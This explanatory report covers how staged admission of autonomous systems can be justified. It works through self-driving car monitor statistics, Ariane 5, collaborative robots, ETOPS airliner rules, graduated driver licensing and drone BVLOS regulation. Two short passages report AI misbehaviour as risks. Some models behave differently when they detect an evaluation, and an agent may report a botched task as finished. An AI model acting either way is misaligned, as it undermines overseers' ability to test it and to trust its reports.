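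The claim is also hard to defend for new software. Schäbe and Braband say engineers should usually treat a component as a different one after a bug fix. Bishop and colleagues say that with machine learning, engineers cannot assume a repair lowers the failure rate, which might rise and fall from one version to the next with no clear trend.

### Tests and logs that misrepresent operation

Engineers reused the Ariane 4 rocket's guidance unit in Ariane 5. Ariane 4 had lost three rockets in 116 launches, none because of this unit. Schäbe and Braband report that this good record led engineers to cut back on testing. But Ariane 5 flew a different path, with greater horizontal acceleration. On its first flight in 1996, one measurement grew too large for the software to convert, and the unit shut down.

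The Ariane 4 record was accurate, but it came from flights that differed from Ariane 5's. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) reports that the inquiry board blamed errors in the unit's specification and design, and noted that extensive tests had not adequately covered the unit. In ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, the board asked for a test facility with as much real equipment as possible, realistic input data, and simulations of the complete system before every mission.

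Data from real operation can also mislead if the logs omit something. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies one such omission mathematically, without data from real cars. It considers a safety monitor that checks a self-driving car's planned moves and can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. Detailed logs show which kind of failure occurred, while coarse logs show only that there was one.

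In Salako and Muhammad's example, an assessor starts 90% confident that the monitor fails no more than about once in nine billion decisions. After a long run without failures, the assessor reaches the required 95% confidence in an upper limit on the failure rate, which depends on the length of the run. The monitor then fails once, and Salako and Muhammad calculate how many more clean decisions would restore the 95% confidence under the most pessimistic beliefs compatible with what the assessor knows. The table gives their results for a monitor that had made about 900 billion clean decisions before it failed.

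| What the log shows | What the assessor assumes | Further clean decisions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Only that a failure occurred | Either of the assumptions below | About 10 billion |
| The kind of failure | Each kind has at least some tiny probability | About 10 trillion |
| The kind of failure | Only the total failure rate has a minimum | No number is enough |

Knowing whether a monitor missed a danger or raised a false alarm makes a cautious assessor more demanding. If a good monitor would almost never miss a danger, and its rare failures would all be false alarms, then one missed danger is strong evidence that the monitor is not good. If the log doesn't record the kind of failure, the assessor cannot draw that inference, and so may be too optimistic even after assuming the worst about everything else. If the monitor has never failed, recording the kind of failure makes no difference.

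These quantities are far beyond what any early fleet will log, and the study compares worst cases without estimating how often real assessments go wrong. Its advice is still practical. A company should record the kind of each failure. If that information is missing, the assessor should repeat the calculation for each possible combination of kinds and use the lowest resulting confidence.

Some AI models can now distinguish an evaluation from real use and behave differently in the two, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Good behaviour in a test environment may therefore not carry over to a shared space.

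### Failures that strike every copy at once

Ariane 5 carried a second guidance unit in case the first one failed. The two units ran the same software and received the same kind of data, so both failed. A fleet of identical cars or agents can fail together in the same way, and the usual figures for failures per mile do not measure that risk.

Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stalling on any given day, independently of the others. On average, one car stalls per day, and a tow truck can deal with it. In a second fleet of 1,000, cars stall only when a city-wide event triggers a fault they all share. This happens on one day in a thousand and stops the whole fleet at once, perhaps during a power cut, when clear streets are most needed. The average is still one stalled car per day.

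The second fleet's fault is also much harder to discover. The first fleet would have had about 300 stalls in 300 days, so 300 days without a stall would rule out such a fault. The second fleet has a 74% chance of getting through the same period without a stall, because its 300,000 car-days amount to only 300 trials of the shared fault. Ruling out a shared fault that occurs on one day in a thousand, with 95% confidence, would take more than eight years without a stall. Doubling the number of cars would not shorten that time, and it would double the number that stop when the fault occurs. Adding cars on familiar streets is therefore riskier than the operating profile of each car suggests.

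Salako and Muhammad also examined a monitor whose outcomes may depend on earlier ones. If the assessor has any doubt that the outcomes are independent, the guaranteed confidence rises at first as failure-free decisions accumulate, but eventually falls towards zero. A system that fails in clusters can run for very long periods without failure, so beyond a certain point a longer failure-free period no longer distinguishes it from a safe system.

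### What improves the transfer

The most direct remedy is to test the system on the situations that are about to become common. In the closed-lane hypothetical, 1,000 staged encounters without a failure would lower the upper bound on the car's failure rate per encounter from 26% to 0.3%. On the new roads, that bound means at most 0.3 failures per million miles from closed lanes. The car would have to drive ten million miles on those roads to meet 1,000 closed lanes by chance.

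Zhao describes how to combine such trials with ordinary evidence. Testers can try difficult cases more often than they occur in use, then weight the results by the real frequencies. The support for this method comes from statistical theory, which assumes that the staged cases resemble real ones and that somebody has measured the frequencies in the new domain. Targeted trials don't cover situations that nobody thought to stage, which were Koopman and Wagner's main concern.

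Silent running, or *shadow mode*, can supply some of the missing frequencies. The software runs in the new domain and records what it would have done, while a person does the driving or the office work. It is exposed to the real mix of situations without putting anyone at risk. Shadow mode also makes some failures easier to judge. When a silent monitor records that it would have braked, analysts can often see what happens without its intervention, whereas after an active monitor brakes, they have to reconstruct this with a simulation that may be wrong.

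Salako and Muhammad point to an American field trial of warning systems in connected cars as a precedent. The trial recorded sensor data ten times a second alongside video, and analysts could sort the warnings into valid, false and missed. That supports silent running as a way to check a monitor. It gives less support for checking software that steers, because once the software would have turned left where the human turned right, the rest of the recording shows only the human's journey. Other road users are also reacting to the human's driving.

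A company can also count near misses, which usually far outnumber crashes, separately for each kind of situation. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) describes how to do this for aircraft that taxi themselves. Its example limit is one sideways runway overrun per million taxi operations. If a tenth of taxiing takes place at dusk on a wet runway, the limit in those conditions is one per 100,000. The paper sets similar limits for smaller events, such as the vision system failing to hand over control when it should. If the airport expanded and half its taxiing took place at dusk on a wet runway, it could stay within the old limit for those conditions and still have five overruns per million operations, so the limits have to change with the mix of conditions.

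Denney and Pai also warn of *practical drift*. An operator might let the vision system stay in control a little longer in good weather, to free the runway sooner. Nothing goes wrong, so the operator relaxes another precaution, and the risk grows while the record stays clean. Counting late handovers would reveal the drift before an accident happened.

However, their numbers are illustrative, and Bishop and colleagues regard the link between such measures and accidents as a major open question. Zhao and colleagues think the trend in how often human drivers take over from the software is useful for planning tests but unsuitable as a basis for safety claims, although it is often used as one.

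The case for small first steps is mathematical, and it is strongest when a company treats the new domain as partly unproven. The old domain's confidence horizon does not carry over, and Bishop and colleagues note that a single test vehicle cannot sample all the regions in which a future fleet will drive. But a small step can provide a lot of evidence about conditions that were rare in the old domain and are common in the new one. The hypothetical car would meet ten closed lanes in its first 100,000 miles on the new roads, as many as in its previous ten million. If it handled them all, the upper bound on its failure rate would fall from 26% to 14%. If its failure rate were as high as the old record allows, it would probably fail two or three times, so there is good reason to keep a safety driver in the car for those miles.

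## Earlier staged admissions: factory robots, twin-engine airliners and new drivers

Long before robotaxis existed, regulators had to decide what evidence justifies loosening restrictions. Factory robots, twin-engine airliners and teenage drivers all began under tight restrictions that later loosened, and each scheme used a different kind of test to decide when to loosen them.

### Factory robots outside the cage

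An industrial robot traditionally works behind a fence, and opening the gate stops it. The fence protects people even if the robot's program is faulty. Engineers who wanted people and robots to share a workspace needed protection that would also work whatever the program did. They settled on measurable limits on how near a person may come, how fast the arm may move and how hard it may press.

*Speed and separation monitoring* replaces the fence with a distance. Sensors outside the robot track people, and the robot slows or stops before anyone can reach it. Marvel and Norcross, in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, discuss how to calculate the minimum distance, which must cover all the movement that can happen before the arm comes to rest:

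protective distance = person's travel while the robot reacts and stops + robot's travel before it brakes + braking distance + margins for error

Suppose a worker walks towards an arm at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards the worker at 1 metre per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then brakes steadily to a halt in 0.3 seconds. The worker covers 0.64 metres in those 0.4 seconds. The arm covers 0.10 metres before it brakes and 0.15 while braking. With another 0.20 metres for sensor error and an outstretched hand, the protective distance is 1.09 metres.

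More than half of that distance is the worker's own movement, so stopping the robot sooner shortens it considerably. At a quarter of the speed, with the same brakes, the arm would stop in 0.075 seconds and the distance would shrink to about 0.51 metres. The robot can therefore keep working slowly when somebody is near. But a person running towards the faster arm at 4 metres per second would need 2.05 metres. The calculation depends on an assumption about how people move, which is easier to defend for trained staff than for children in a shopping centre.

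*Power and force limiting* allows contact but limits its force and pressure. Pressure matters because a narrow edge does more damage than a padded surface pressed equally hard. In the simplest model, a robot part of mass m moving at speed v hits a body part that gives way like a spring of stiffness k. All the kinetic energy, ½mv², goes into the spring, which stores F²/2k at its peak force F, so F = v√(mk). Halving the speed halves the force, while halving the moving mass reduces it by only about 30%. The model doesn't cover a person trapped against a wall, where the motors may keep pushing after the impact.

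These methods used to have their own technical specification. In 2025, after a revision that took nearly eight years, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) added them to ISO 10218, its main standard for industrial robots (The Robot Report, *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul*, 2025). The machine-safety company IBF Solutions says the new version also creates a class of very weak robots, whose control systems face lighter requirements.

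Published limits can still confuse users. The new text defines "reduced speed" as at most 250 millimetres per second for moving parts that people can reach. In *Reduced-speed in collaborative mode*, a thread on the robot maker Universal Robots' forum, a user who had already accounted for the contact limits could not tell whether the speed limit also applied.

The standard also covers only factories. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the part on the robot itself, excludes service robots and consumer products to which the public has access. The part on complete installations does not apply where "the public or non-working adults" can enter (ISO, 2025). Robots can now work outside cages, but only among employees. A company that wants to put the same robot arm in a shop cannot rely on its compliance with the factory standard.

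Humanoid robots are harder to make safe, even inside the factory. An arm bolted to the floor is usually safest when its motors stop, but a two-legged robot may fall over, so the protective distance would also have to allow for the fall.

### Twin-engine airliners and the 60-minute rule

A robot can meet its distance and force limits before its first shift, but airliners had to build a service record before regulators let them fly farther from airports. *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim* (DeSantis, 2013) reports that in 1952 an aircraft piston engine failed about once every 4,000 flight hours. The next year, American regulators limited airliners with two or three engines to routes within 60 minutes of an adequate airport, according to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008). They exempted three-engine aircraft in 1964 but kept the rule for twin-engine aircraft.

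Jet engines proved far more reliable, and the FAA began to grant exceptions under a scheme now called *extended operations*, or ETOPS. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) describes how the diversion limit rose to 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988. In 2000 it reached 207 minutes in the North Pacific, but only for flights that could not stay within 180 because of weather or airport conditions. The 2007 rules allowed even longer diversions.

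The early steps were small. According to DeSantis, the first airline flight under the scheme, from Boston to Paris in February 1985, was never more than 75 minutes from a suitable airport. Eleven FAA representatives were on board to watch the engine readings, and the more direct route saved 76 nautical miles.

The FAA approves each combination of aircraft and engine separately from the airline that flies it. Under the usual method in the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, the combination needs 250,000 engine-hours of service worldwide and a low enough rate of in-flight shutdowns, averaged over the past 12 months. Under the 1988 guidance, an airline normally needed a year's experience with the combination before it could fly 120 minutes from an airport, and another year at 120 before it could fly 180. For flights beyond 240 minutes, Boeing's *ETOPS* (2018) gives a similar condition of two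 years' experience, including at least one year at 240.

| Longest diversion | Highest shutdown rate for approval, per 1,000 engine-hours | Airline's own rate that triggers a review | Calculated chance of losing both engines on an eight-hour flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 in 12.5 million |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1 in 52 million |
| 330 minutes | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 in 114 million |

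An aircraft can qualify for 120 minutes at a rate of 0.05 only if its manufacturer lists fixes that would bring the rate down to 0.02.

The last column is calculated from the approval rates. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, two engines running for eight hours have a 0.032% chance that one of them shuts down. The other must then run for up to three hours, with a 0.006% chance of failing in that time. Multiplying these chances gives about 1 in 52 million. The result is proportional to the diversion time and to the square of the shutdown rate, so moving from 120 to 180 minutes raised the risk by half, while the stricter rate cut it by a factor of more than six. Each expansion lowered the calculated risk of losing both engines, even though it took passengers farther from an airport.

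At a rate of 0.01, the FAA considers the engines reliable enough that their failure risk no longer limits the distance. The limit then comes from whichever safety system runs out first, such as the cargo hold's fire suppression.

The test works because shutdowns of a single engine are common enough to count. At a rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, a fleet has about five in the 250,000 engine-hours it needs for approval. That is still a small sample, so a fleet with exactly five could have a true rate as high as 0.042, at 95% confidence. But the count continues after approval, and the sample grows quickly as more aircraft enter service.

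### Approval without a service record

For the Boeing 777, the FAA accepted different evidence under a method called "early ETOPS". The manufacturer must show that it has dealt with the relevant faults of its earlier aircraft. It must also run the engine through a validation test, take it apart to look for damage, and fly diversions of the maximum length, some on one engine. It must track and resolve every significant problem. A third method combines most of these tests with a shorter service record of at least 15,000 engine-hours.

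The 777's later record supports the FAA's decision. Boeing's *Extended Range Operations* (2006) counts 64 shutdowns in 802,200 ETOPS flights between June 1995 and March 2006, or about 0.004 per 1,000 engine-hours. Only seven happened in the part of the flight far from an airport. These are the manufacturer's figures, but the rate is well under half the strictest limit. Early ETOPS suggests that careful work before entry into service can replace a long record. However, engineers had been studying this kind of machine's failures for decades, so they had a good idea of what to test.

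### When the shutdown rate rises

An airline that exceeds its trigger rate must review its operations for shared causes and report to the FAA within 30 days. When the FAA wrote the 2007 rules, it told worried airlines and manufacturers that it would not revoke an approval solely because of a high rate.

Its reasoning was that a single shutdown can push a small fleet's rate over the threshold. A hundred twin-engine aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, accumulate 730,000 engine-hours a year and can have seven shutdowns while staying below 0.01 per 1,000 engine-hours. Ten such aircraft accumulate only 73,000, so one shutdown raises the airline's rate to 0.014 and keeps it above 0.01 for a year. If further shutdowns reveal a systemic problem, the FAA may shorten the permitted diversion or revoke the airline's approval. When the worldwide fleet exceeds its limit, the agency asks the manufacturers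 how they are addressing the problem, and can order repairs or withdraw the aircraft type's approval.

Multiplying the two chances assumes that the engines fail independently, which is the rate's most serious weakness. If one shutdown in 1,000 has a cause that also stops the other engine during the diversion, the chance of losing both on a 180-minute route rises from 1 in 52 million to about 1 in 3 million. A Defense Daily article from about 2003 quoted a statistician's estimate that a shared cause this rare would multiply the risk by 1,668. That figure seems to be a slip, since it would be correct if one shutdown in ten had a shared cause. The correct multiple for one in 1,000 is about 18, which is still large for a cause so rare that a fleet could operate for years before it appeared.

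A single cause can stop both engines. In 2001 an Air Transat Airbus A330 lost both engines over the Atlantic after a fuel leak that the crew had not recognised, and glided to a landing in the Azores. The FAA called the safe outcome extremely lucky, and its 2007 rules added a warning for when fuel falls below what the flight needs. No one could have predicted this accident from the engine shutdown rate, because both engines worked properly until the fuel ran out.

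In April 2018 the FAA cut the diversion limit for some Boeing 787s with Rolls-Royce engines from 330 minutes to 140, according to AIN's *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s* (2018). The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) explains why. When one engine fails, pilots normally raise the other to its maximum continuous thrust. In certain conditions, that thrust made some compressor blades vibrate at their natural frequency. Prolonged vibration could crack them, so a long diversion would have made the second engine more likely to fail.

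Several engines had failed in the previous year, but the FAA acted on the manufacturer's analysis of the blades, without waiting for the worldwide shutdown rate to pass a limit. It skipped the usual public comment and gave airlines three days to change their flight manuals. This was a proper withdrawal, in which the aircraft kept flying on routes nearer to airports while the manufacturer worked on a modification.

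The overall safety record is very good. Twin-engine ETOPS flights grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004, and engine shutdown rates fell by more than half over roughly the same period. The FAA credits better designs and the maintenance that manufacturers and airlines did to stay below the limits. In 2003, a United Airlines 777 lost an engine over the Pacific and flew for 177 minutes on the other before landing safely in Hawaii.

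DeSantis concludes that no ETOPS flight had been lost to a danger the scheme was meant to address. This excludes the Air France A330 that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board, because investigators blamed a failed airspeed sensor and pilot error. The exclusion is fair for judging the engine rules, but passengers presumably care about crashes from any cause.

### Graduated licences for new drivers

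A single driver can't produce statistics like those from a fleet of engines, so graduated driver licensing relies mainly on age and time. A learner first drives with a supervisor, then alone under restrictions, typically on night driving and young passengers, and finally with a full licence. The case for these stages is that drivers of any age are most likely to crash in their first months of driving alone, and the youngest teenagers most of all, as Shults, Olsen and Williams (2015) note in *Driving Among High School Students*.

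*Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers*, a systematic review by Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling (2022), concludes that the scheme reduces crashes and that stronger programmes appear to prevent more deaths. Across five studies, injury crashes per head of population fell by a median of 21%, with reductions ranging from 2% to 46%.

Crashes generally fell per licensed teenage driver as well as per head, so a drop in the number of teenagers driving would not fully explain the decline. This does not show that the teenagers became more skilful, because drivers barred from driving at night have fewer chances to crash. The reduction in crashes is still a real benefit while the restriction lasts.

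National totals are less useful for identifying the cause. Shults and colleagues report that the number of American drivers aged 16 to 19 in fatal crashes fell by 55% between 2004 and 2013, from 5,724 to 2,568. Graduated licensing probably contributed, but the decline may also reflect safer cars and teenagers getting their licences later and driving less.

The effects after the restrictions end are less clear. *Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure among young adults ages 18-20* notes that many studies link strong programmes to fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-olds, while Masten and colleagues and Fell and colleagues link them to more fatal crashes among 18-year-olds. The restrictions may have postponed part of the risk. An 18-year-old who has hardly driven at night still has to learn, but now without a supervisor or a curfew.

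Masten and colleagues also raised another explanation. Most American states apply the graduated rules only to new drivers under 18, so a teenager can avoid them by waiting. The extra crashes at 18 might then come from people who skipped the programme altogether, in which case the exemption is at fault rather than the restrictions.

Later evidence tends to support the second explanation but does not settle it. *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2022) followed 136,643 people aged 16 to 24. Applicants aged 16 and 17, who had to complete driver education and training under the graduated rules, did better in the licence examination than those aged 18 to 24, who were exempt. But better examination results do not necessarily mean fewer crashes, and people who apply later may differ in other ways, such as whether their families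 could pay for lessons.

A British government summary, *Novice driver research findings*, reports fewer collisions wherever graduated licensing has been introduced, and among novices of all ages. That is hard to explain if restrictions merely delay crashes. It also supports basing the rules on experience rather than age, since people who start driving at 18 are inexperienced too. Evaluations of staged schemes need to count harm after the restrictions end and among people who avoided them. A study confined to 16-year-olds would have recorded the benefit but missed any harm two years later.

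### Why engine shutdowns are easier to count than AI errors

Of the three, only ETOPS ties expansion to a published failure rate measured in service. Exceeding that rate automatically triggers a review, but no further action is automatic. The robot standard also has numerical requirements, but a new robot can meet them without any operating history. Licensing authorities publish minimum ages and waiting periods, and a teenager who has had many near misses usually advances as soon as a careful one does.

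An engine shutdown is well suited to such a test. The crew knows immediately when it happens, the airline must report it within 96 hours, and everybody already logs engine-hours. Airlines and regulators still argued over what to count. The FAA decided in 2007 that a shutdown counts if a pilot briefly switches the engine off and on again, but not if the engine's own controls relight it. It also does not count an engine that keeps running without giving the thrust the pilot wants. Defense Daily complained that crews could keep a shutdown out of the statistics by leaving a troubled engine idling, which might lead to a worse failure later.

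AI errors are much harder to count. A software agent that has changed the wrong record may report that it finished the job, and nobody will log the error until someone who knows the right answer checks the work. It is also unclear what to divide the errors by, because one task may be a two-second lookup and another a week of programming. A misspelt name and an emptied bank account would each count as one error. Developers also replace their models every few months, often before they could build up a record like the 250,000 engine-hours.

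Even a reliable count of an agent's everyday mistakes would be less useful than the engine shutdown rate, because no formula leads from those mistakes to the agent's most damaging ones. For airliners, engineers could estimate the chance of losing both engines from the rate at which single engines failed, and then look for shared causes that would make the estimate wrong. A company could start with a narrower event that is easy to log, such as a person stopping an agent or reversing its action. But the problem of the idling engine would then recur, because the agent's record would look better if supervisors intervened less often.

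## Drones: from segregated airspace and corridors to shared airspace

Pilots of small aircraft avoid each other largely by sight. Air traffic controllers keep airliners apart, but nobody directs low-flying traffic over much of the countryside, where the last safeguard against a collision is a pilot who sees the other aircraft and turns. A drone has nobody aboard to look out for other aircraft. Someone on the ground can do it, but only if they are close enough to watch both the drone and the sky around it.

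Pilots of crewed aircraft can't make up for this by watching for drones. The FAA's 2025 proposed rules would allow drones to fly at up to 87 knots, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025). A drone at that speed and a light aircraft approaching it head-on at 100 knots would close at about 96 metres per second. FAA guidance allows a pilot 12.5 seconds to spot another aircraft, recognise the danger and turn away, so the pilot would have to notice the drone from 1.2 kilometres away. An object two metres wide is very hard to see at that distance, especially against trees or houses.

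### Segregated airspace and corridors

The simplest approach is for an aviation authority to close a block of airspace to other aircraft for stated hours. A corridor is a long, narrow block, such as one between a hospital and a laboratory. A geofence keeps the drone inside the block, and a buffer along the edges allows for errors. For example, a drone flying at 25 metres per second that needs eight seconds to detect a drift and turn back can travel 200 metres in that time.

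A drone flying in a closed block of airspace doesn't need equipment to detect crewed aircraft, so the flight is much easier to approve. A thousand hours of flights in a corridor can show how often motors, radio links and software fail, but not how the drone would handle a crewed aircraft, because it doesn't encounter any there.

Corridors also take airspace away from other users. A rural district can tolerate a corridor between two hospitals, but a company that wants to deliver to every house in a town cannot close the airspace over every street.

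### From flight plan to deviation alert

Several drone operators can use the same airspace if they share their plans. Under the US design, the FAA sets the rules and private service providers coordinate the flights.

Suppose a company wants to fly a parcel across a suburb at 2 pm. Its software divides the route into blocks of air, each with a start and end time, and sends them to a provider. The provider compares them with other operators' plans, including those filed with rival providers. If another operator has already claimed one of the blocks for 2:03 to 2:05, the company must choose a different path, height or time. Engineers call this advance planning *strategic deconfliction*.

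Once the plan is clear of conflicts, the drone takes off and keeps reporting its position. The provider checks each report against the plan, a service called *conformance monitoring*. If a gust or a fault takes the drone outside its blocks, the provider alerts the company and warns nearby operators, who can hold, divert or land their own drones.

The number of pairs of drones that could conflict grows faster than the number of drones. Ten drones in an area form 45 such pairs, while a hundred form 4,950. A trial with a handful of aircraft will therefore encounter very few of the conflicts that a busy service would.

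Strategic deconfliction also protects a drone only from aircraft whose operators file flight plans. Crop duster pilots do not file plans with drone service providers, so a drone in shared airspace needs another way to detect and avoid their aircraft.

### Line of sight and a thousand waivers

Congress told the FAA in 2012 to integrate drones into American airspace. Part 107, the agency's first general rule for small commercial drones, followed in 2016. Under the rule, operators must keep their drones in sight and give way to all other aircraft. An operator who wants to fly farther must apply for a waiver and explain how the drone will avoid other aircraft.

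By December 2025 the FAA had approved more than 1,000 waivers for flight beyond the visual line of sight (BVLOS), according to *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO. The Choctaw Nation of Oklahoma holds the largest by area, at 377 square miles, according to the trade site DroneXL.

Most of these waivers rely on ADS-B. An aircraft with *ADS-B Out* broadcasts its position, height and speed at least once a second, and a drone operator with *ADS-B In* can receive the signal. One operator told GAO that its drones detect such aircraft a few miles away. At the closing speed in the earlier example, three miles gives 50 seconds, which is ample warning.

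Many low-flying aircraft don't broadcast their position. Gliders and balloons often have no electrical system to power the equipment, and crop dusters and some helicopters can legally fly without it if they stay out of certain airspace. The FAA also allows some police and defence flights to switch it off. Hills can block the signal from aircraft that do use it.

The alternatives to ADS-B also have weaknesses. Cameras do not reliably distinguish aircraft from birds, microphones pick up wind and motorway noise, and ground radar can have a short range and is hard to move. Pilots' groups told GAO that the safest arrangement would combine ADS-B with one of these. A drone company objected that extra equipment makes a drone heavier and so more dangerous in a collision. The added weight is a real drawback, but only in collisions that the extra sensor fails to prevent.

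While operators gathered waivers, NASA tested drone traffic management in four stages from 2015 to 2019. The tests began in rural areas with drones in sight of their operators, then moved to flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) over sparsely populated land, then to suburbs, and finally to the cities of Reno and Corpus Christi. Each stage involved more people on the ground and harder tasks for the software.

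The next step took place in ordinary commercial operations in the Dallas-Fort Worth area, where companies have been delivering parcels, often under BVLOS waivers, and coordinating their flights through shared traffic services. The FAA and NASA collect data on how the services perform. The FAA describes the site, which GAO auditors visited, as the first near-term use of BVLOS flight with these services. Unlike in a staged trial, the mix of flights depends on what the companies and their customers need.

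### What Part 108 would change

In August 2025 the FAA proposed a general rule, Part 108, to replace case-by-case waivers for drone flights beyond the operator's visual line of sight (BVLOS). Flights would stay at or below 400 feet and take off from access-controlled sites. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* says operators would need approval for each area they fly in, and would have to state its boundaries and the approximate number of daily flights. They could fly over people, but not over large open-air gatherings such as concerts.

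The proposal sorts land into five categories by population density, from remote areas in Category 1 to the downtowns of major cities in Category 5. Category 5 would include anywhere within half a mile of a map cell containing at least 2,500 people. The cells come from LandScan USA, a population dataset from Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

A company could get a permit for lower-risk work fairly quickly. The table gives the main limits that DLA Piper lists for permits.

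| Operation | Heaviest drone | Most active drones | Densest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel delivery | 55 lb | 100 | 3 |
| Aerial surveying | 110 lb | 25 | 3 |
| Public services under government contract | 110 lb | 25 | 3 |
| Demonstrations | 110 lb | 50 | 2 |
| Farming | 1,320 lb | 10 | 1 |
| Flight tests | 1,320 lb | No limit | 1 |

The fleet limits cap exposure, and they are tightest for heavy drones doing routine work. A delivery company would need an operating certificate to exceed its limits or to fly over Category 4 or 5 areas. DLA Piper lists the requirements for a certificate as a safety management system, an approved training programme, validation testing and closer FAA oversight. It does not list a period of safe operation under a permit, whereas airlines had to build up a service record before flying twin-engine aircraft farther from airports.

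This seems a missed opportunity, because a permit holder could produce a useful record quickly. A hundred drones flying eight hours a day would log 292,000 hours in a year. If none lost control, the rule of three would put the rate below about one loss per 97,000 hours.

### Which aircraft must yield

Crewed aircraft have always had priority over drones. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a notice asking for further comments, explains that Part 108 would instead give drones "presumptive right-of-way over manned aircraft". Drones would still have to yield to any aircraft that broadcasts its position through ADS-B Out or an approved alternative, is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport, is in the controlled airspace around busier airports (Classes B and C), or is over a Category 5 area.

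Under the proposal, a crop duster working in open country without ADS-B would have to give way to a delivery drone approaching at the same height. The drone would not need equipment to detect the crop duster, because the proposal requires drones to detect non-broadcasting aircraft only in Class B and C airspace and over Category 5 areas. An ADS-B receiver would not help the pilot detect the drone, since the FAA generally prevents drones from transmitting ADS-B Out, partly for fear that large numbers of them would saturate the frequencies.

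The drone would broadcast Remote ID, a radio signal that identifies it. But FAA officials told GAO that they did not design Remote ID to help pilots detect drones, and a researcher found that some beacons meeting the standard had only a fraction of the range of others. The pilot would therefore have to rely mostly on eyesight to avoid a collision.

More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments on the proposal discussed right of way. Pilots' groups opposed the change, and DLA Piper (2025) reports that balloon operators and agricultural aviators also objected. Some commenters thought that drone companies, as the newcomers, should bear more of the cost of avoiding collisions. But many favoured wider use of broadcasting equipment in crewed aircraft, and some said that requiring it was the only workable protection. Others argued that equipment for detecting aircraft that do not broadcast would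 be too expensive and had not been proven to improve safety.

The FAA considered requiring ADS-B Out for all crewed flights below 500 feet but rejected the idea because of the cost, according to *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes* by AOPA, which represents aircraft owners and pilots. Instead, the agency plans to set requirements for a cheap portable device that pilots could carry to keep their right of way over drones.

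Earlier efforts with such devices have run into problems. The FAA already has a standard for a simplified beacon, but it told GAO that no manufacturer had produced one, partly because of development costs. When the agency tested portable ADS-B units in 2024, the signal weakened depending on where the pilot mounted the unit, which way it pointed and how the aircraft was built.

The think tank CSIS makes a more basic criticism in *Beyond Line of Sight*. Population density helps predict how many people a falling drone might hit, but it is a poor guide to how many aircraft a drone might meet. Crop dusters work over empty fields, so the proposal's requirements are weakest in some of the places where drones are most likely to meet aircraft that don't broadcast their position. CSIS would require drones to detect such aircraft wherever there is a meaningful chance of meeting one. That is the better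 principle, because a duty to yield does little good if the pilot who must yield can't see the other aircraft.

In 2022 an FAA advisory committee that included Amazon and Wing, Alphabet's drone delivery company, recommended that crewed aircraft yield to drones if they lack equipment, such as ADS-B, that broadcasts their position. The FAA told GAO that the recommendation did not account for the limitations of low-flying aircraft without ADS-B, or of police and defence flights with it switched off. The exceptions in the FAA's own proposal address that problem around airports and over the densest cities, but not elsewhere.

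A presidential order set a February 1, 2026 deadline for the final rule. Four days before that deadline, the FAA reopened comments for two weeks on right of way and detection equipment. Harrison (2026) reported for the helicopter industry's association, in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, that the FAA sent the final rule to the White House for review on July 10. On December 3, four days before a separate deadline set by Congress, Ryan reported that the review was still under way. The government had not published the final rule, so pilots did not yet know whether it kept the change in priority.

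### Working a delivery flight through SORA

European regulators use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) to assess risks on the ground and in the air separately before combining them. JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, developed the method. Britain adopted its own version in 2025.

Suppose an operator wants to fly a delivery drone below 500 feet in uncontrolled airspace, starting over farmland with 30 people per square kilometre and later serving a suburb with 3,000. The drone is two metres across and has a top speed of 30 metres per second. Under version 2.5 of SORA, the operator first looks up a ground risk class in a table, using the drone's size, its speed and the densest population beneath its route and safety buffer. The, class is 4 for the farmland and 6 for the suburb.

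The operator can then lower the class by showing that a crash would do less harm. A parachute that meets the required standard lowers the class by one point in both places. In the suburb, it can drop another point because most people are under roofs that the drone could not penetrate.

The air risk class comes next and runs from a, where crewed aircraft are very rare, to d, where they are common. Uncontrolled airspace below 500 feet is normally class b over the countryside and class c over built-up areas. A second table combines the two classes into an assurance level from I to VI. Higher levels require the operator to provide stronger evidence about the drone's design, the crew's training and the procedures.

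| Step | Farmland | Suburb |
|---|---|---|
| Initial ground risk class | 4 | 6 |
| Reduction for parachute | 1 | 1 |
| Reduction for roofs | 0 | 1 |
| Final ground risk class | 3 | 4 |
| Air risk class | b | c |
| Assurance level | II | IV |
| Corresponding rate of lost control | 1 in 100 hours | 1 in 10,000 hours |

By the rule of three, an operator would need to fly 300 hours without a loss of control to support the farmland rate with 95% confidence, and 30,000 hours to support the suburban rate. Ten drones flying eight hours a day would reach the first total in about four days and the second in just over a year. Even if all 300 farmland hours counted toward the suburban total, they would make up only 1% of it. Operators can also offer engineering evidence, and they would have to rely on it heavily at the higher levels.

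The air risk class also determines how well the drone must avoid other aircraft. Its detection system must cut the risk of collision by about a third in class b and about two thirds in class c. If the operator could show that few crewed aircraft fly over this suburb, the air risk might fall to b and the assurance level to III. That would reduce the flight hours in the example from 30,000 to 3,000, so the authority has good reason to check the traffic data.

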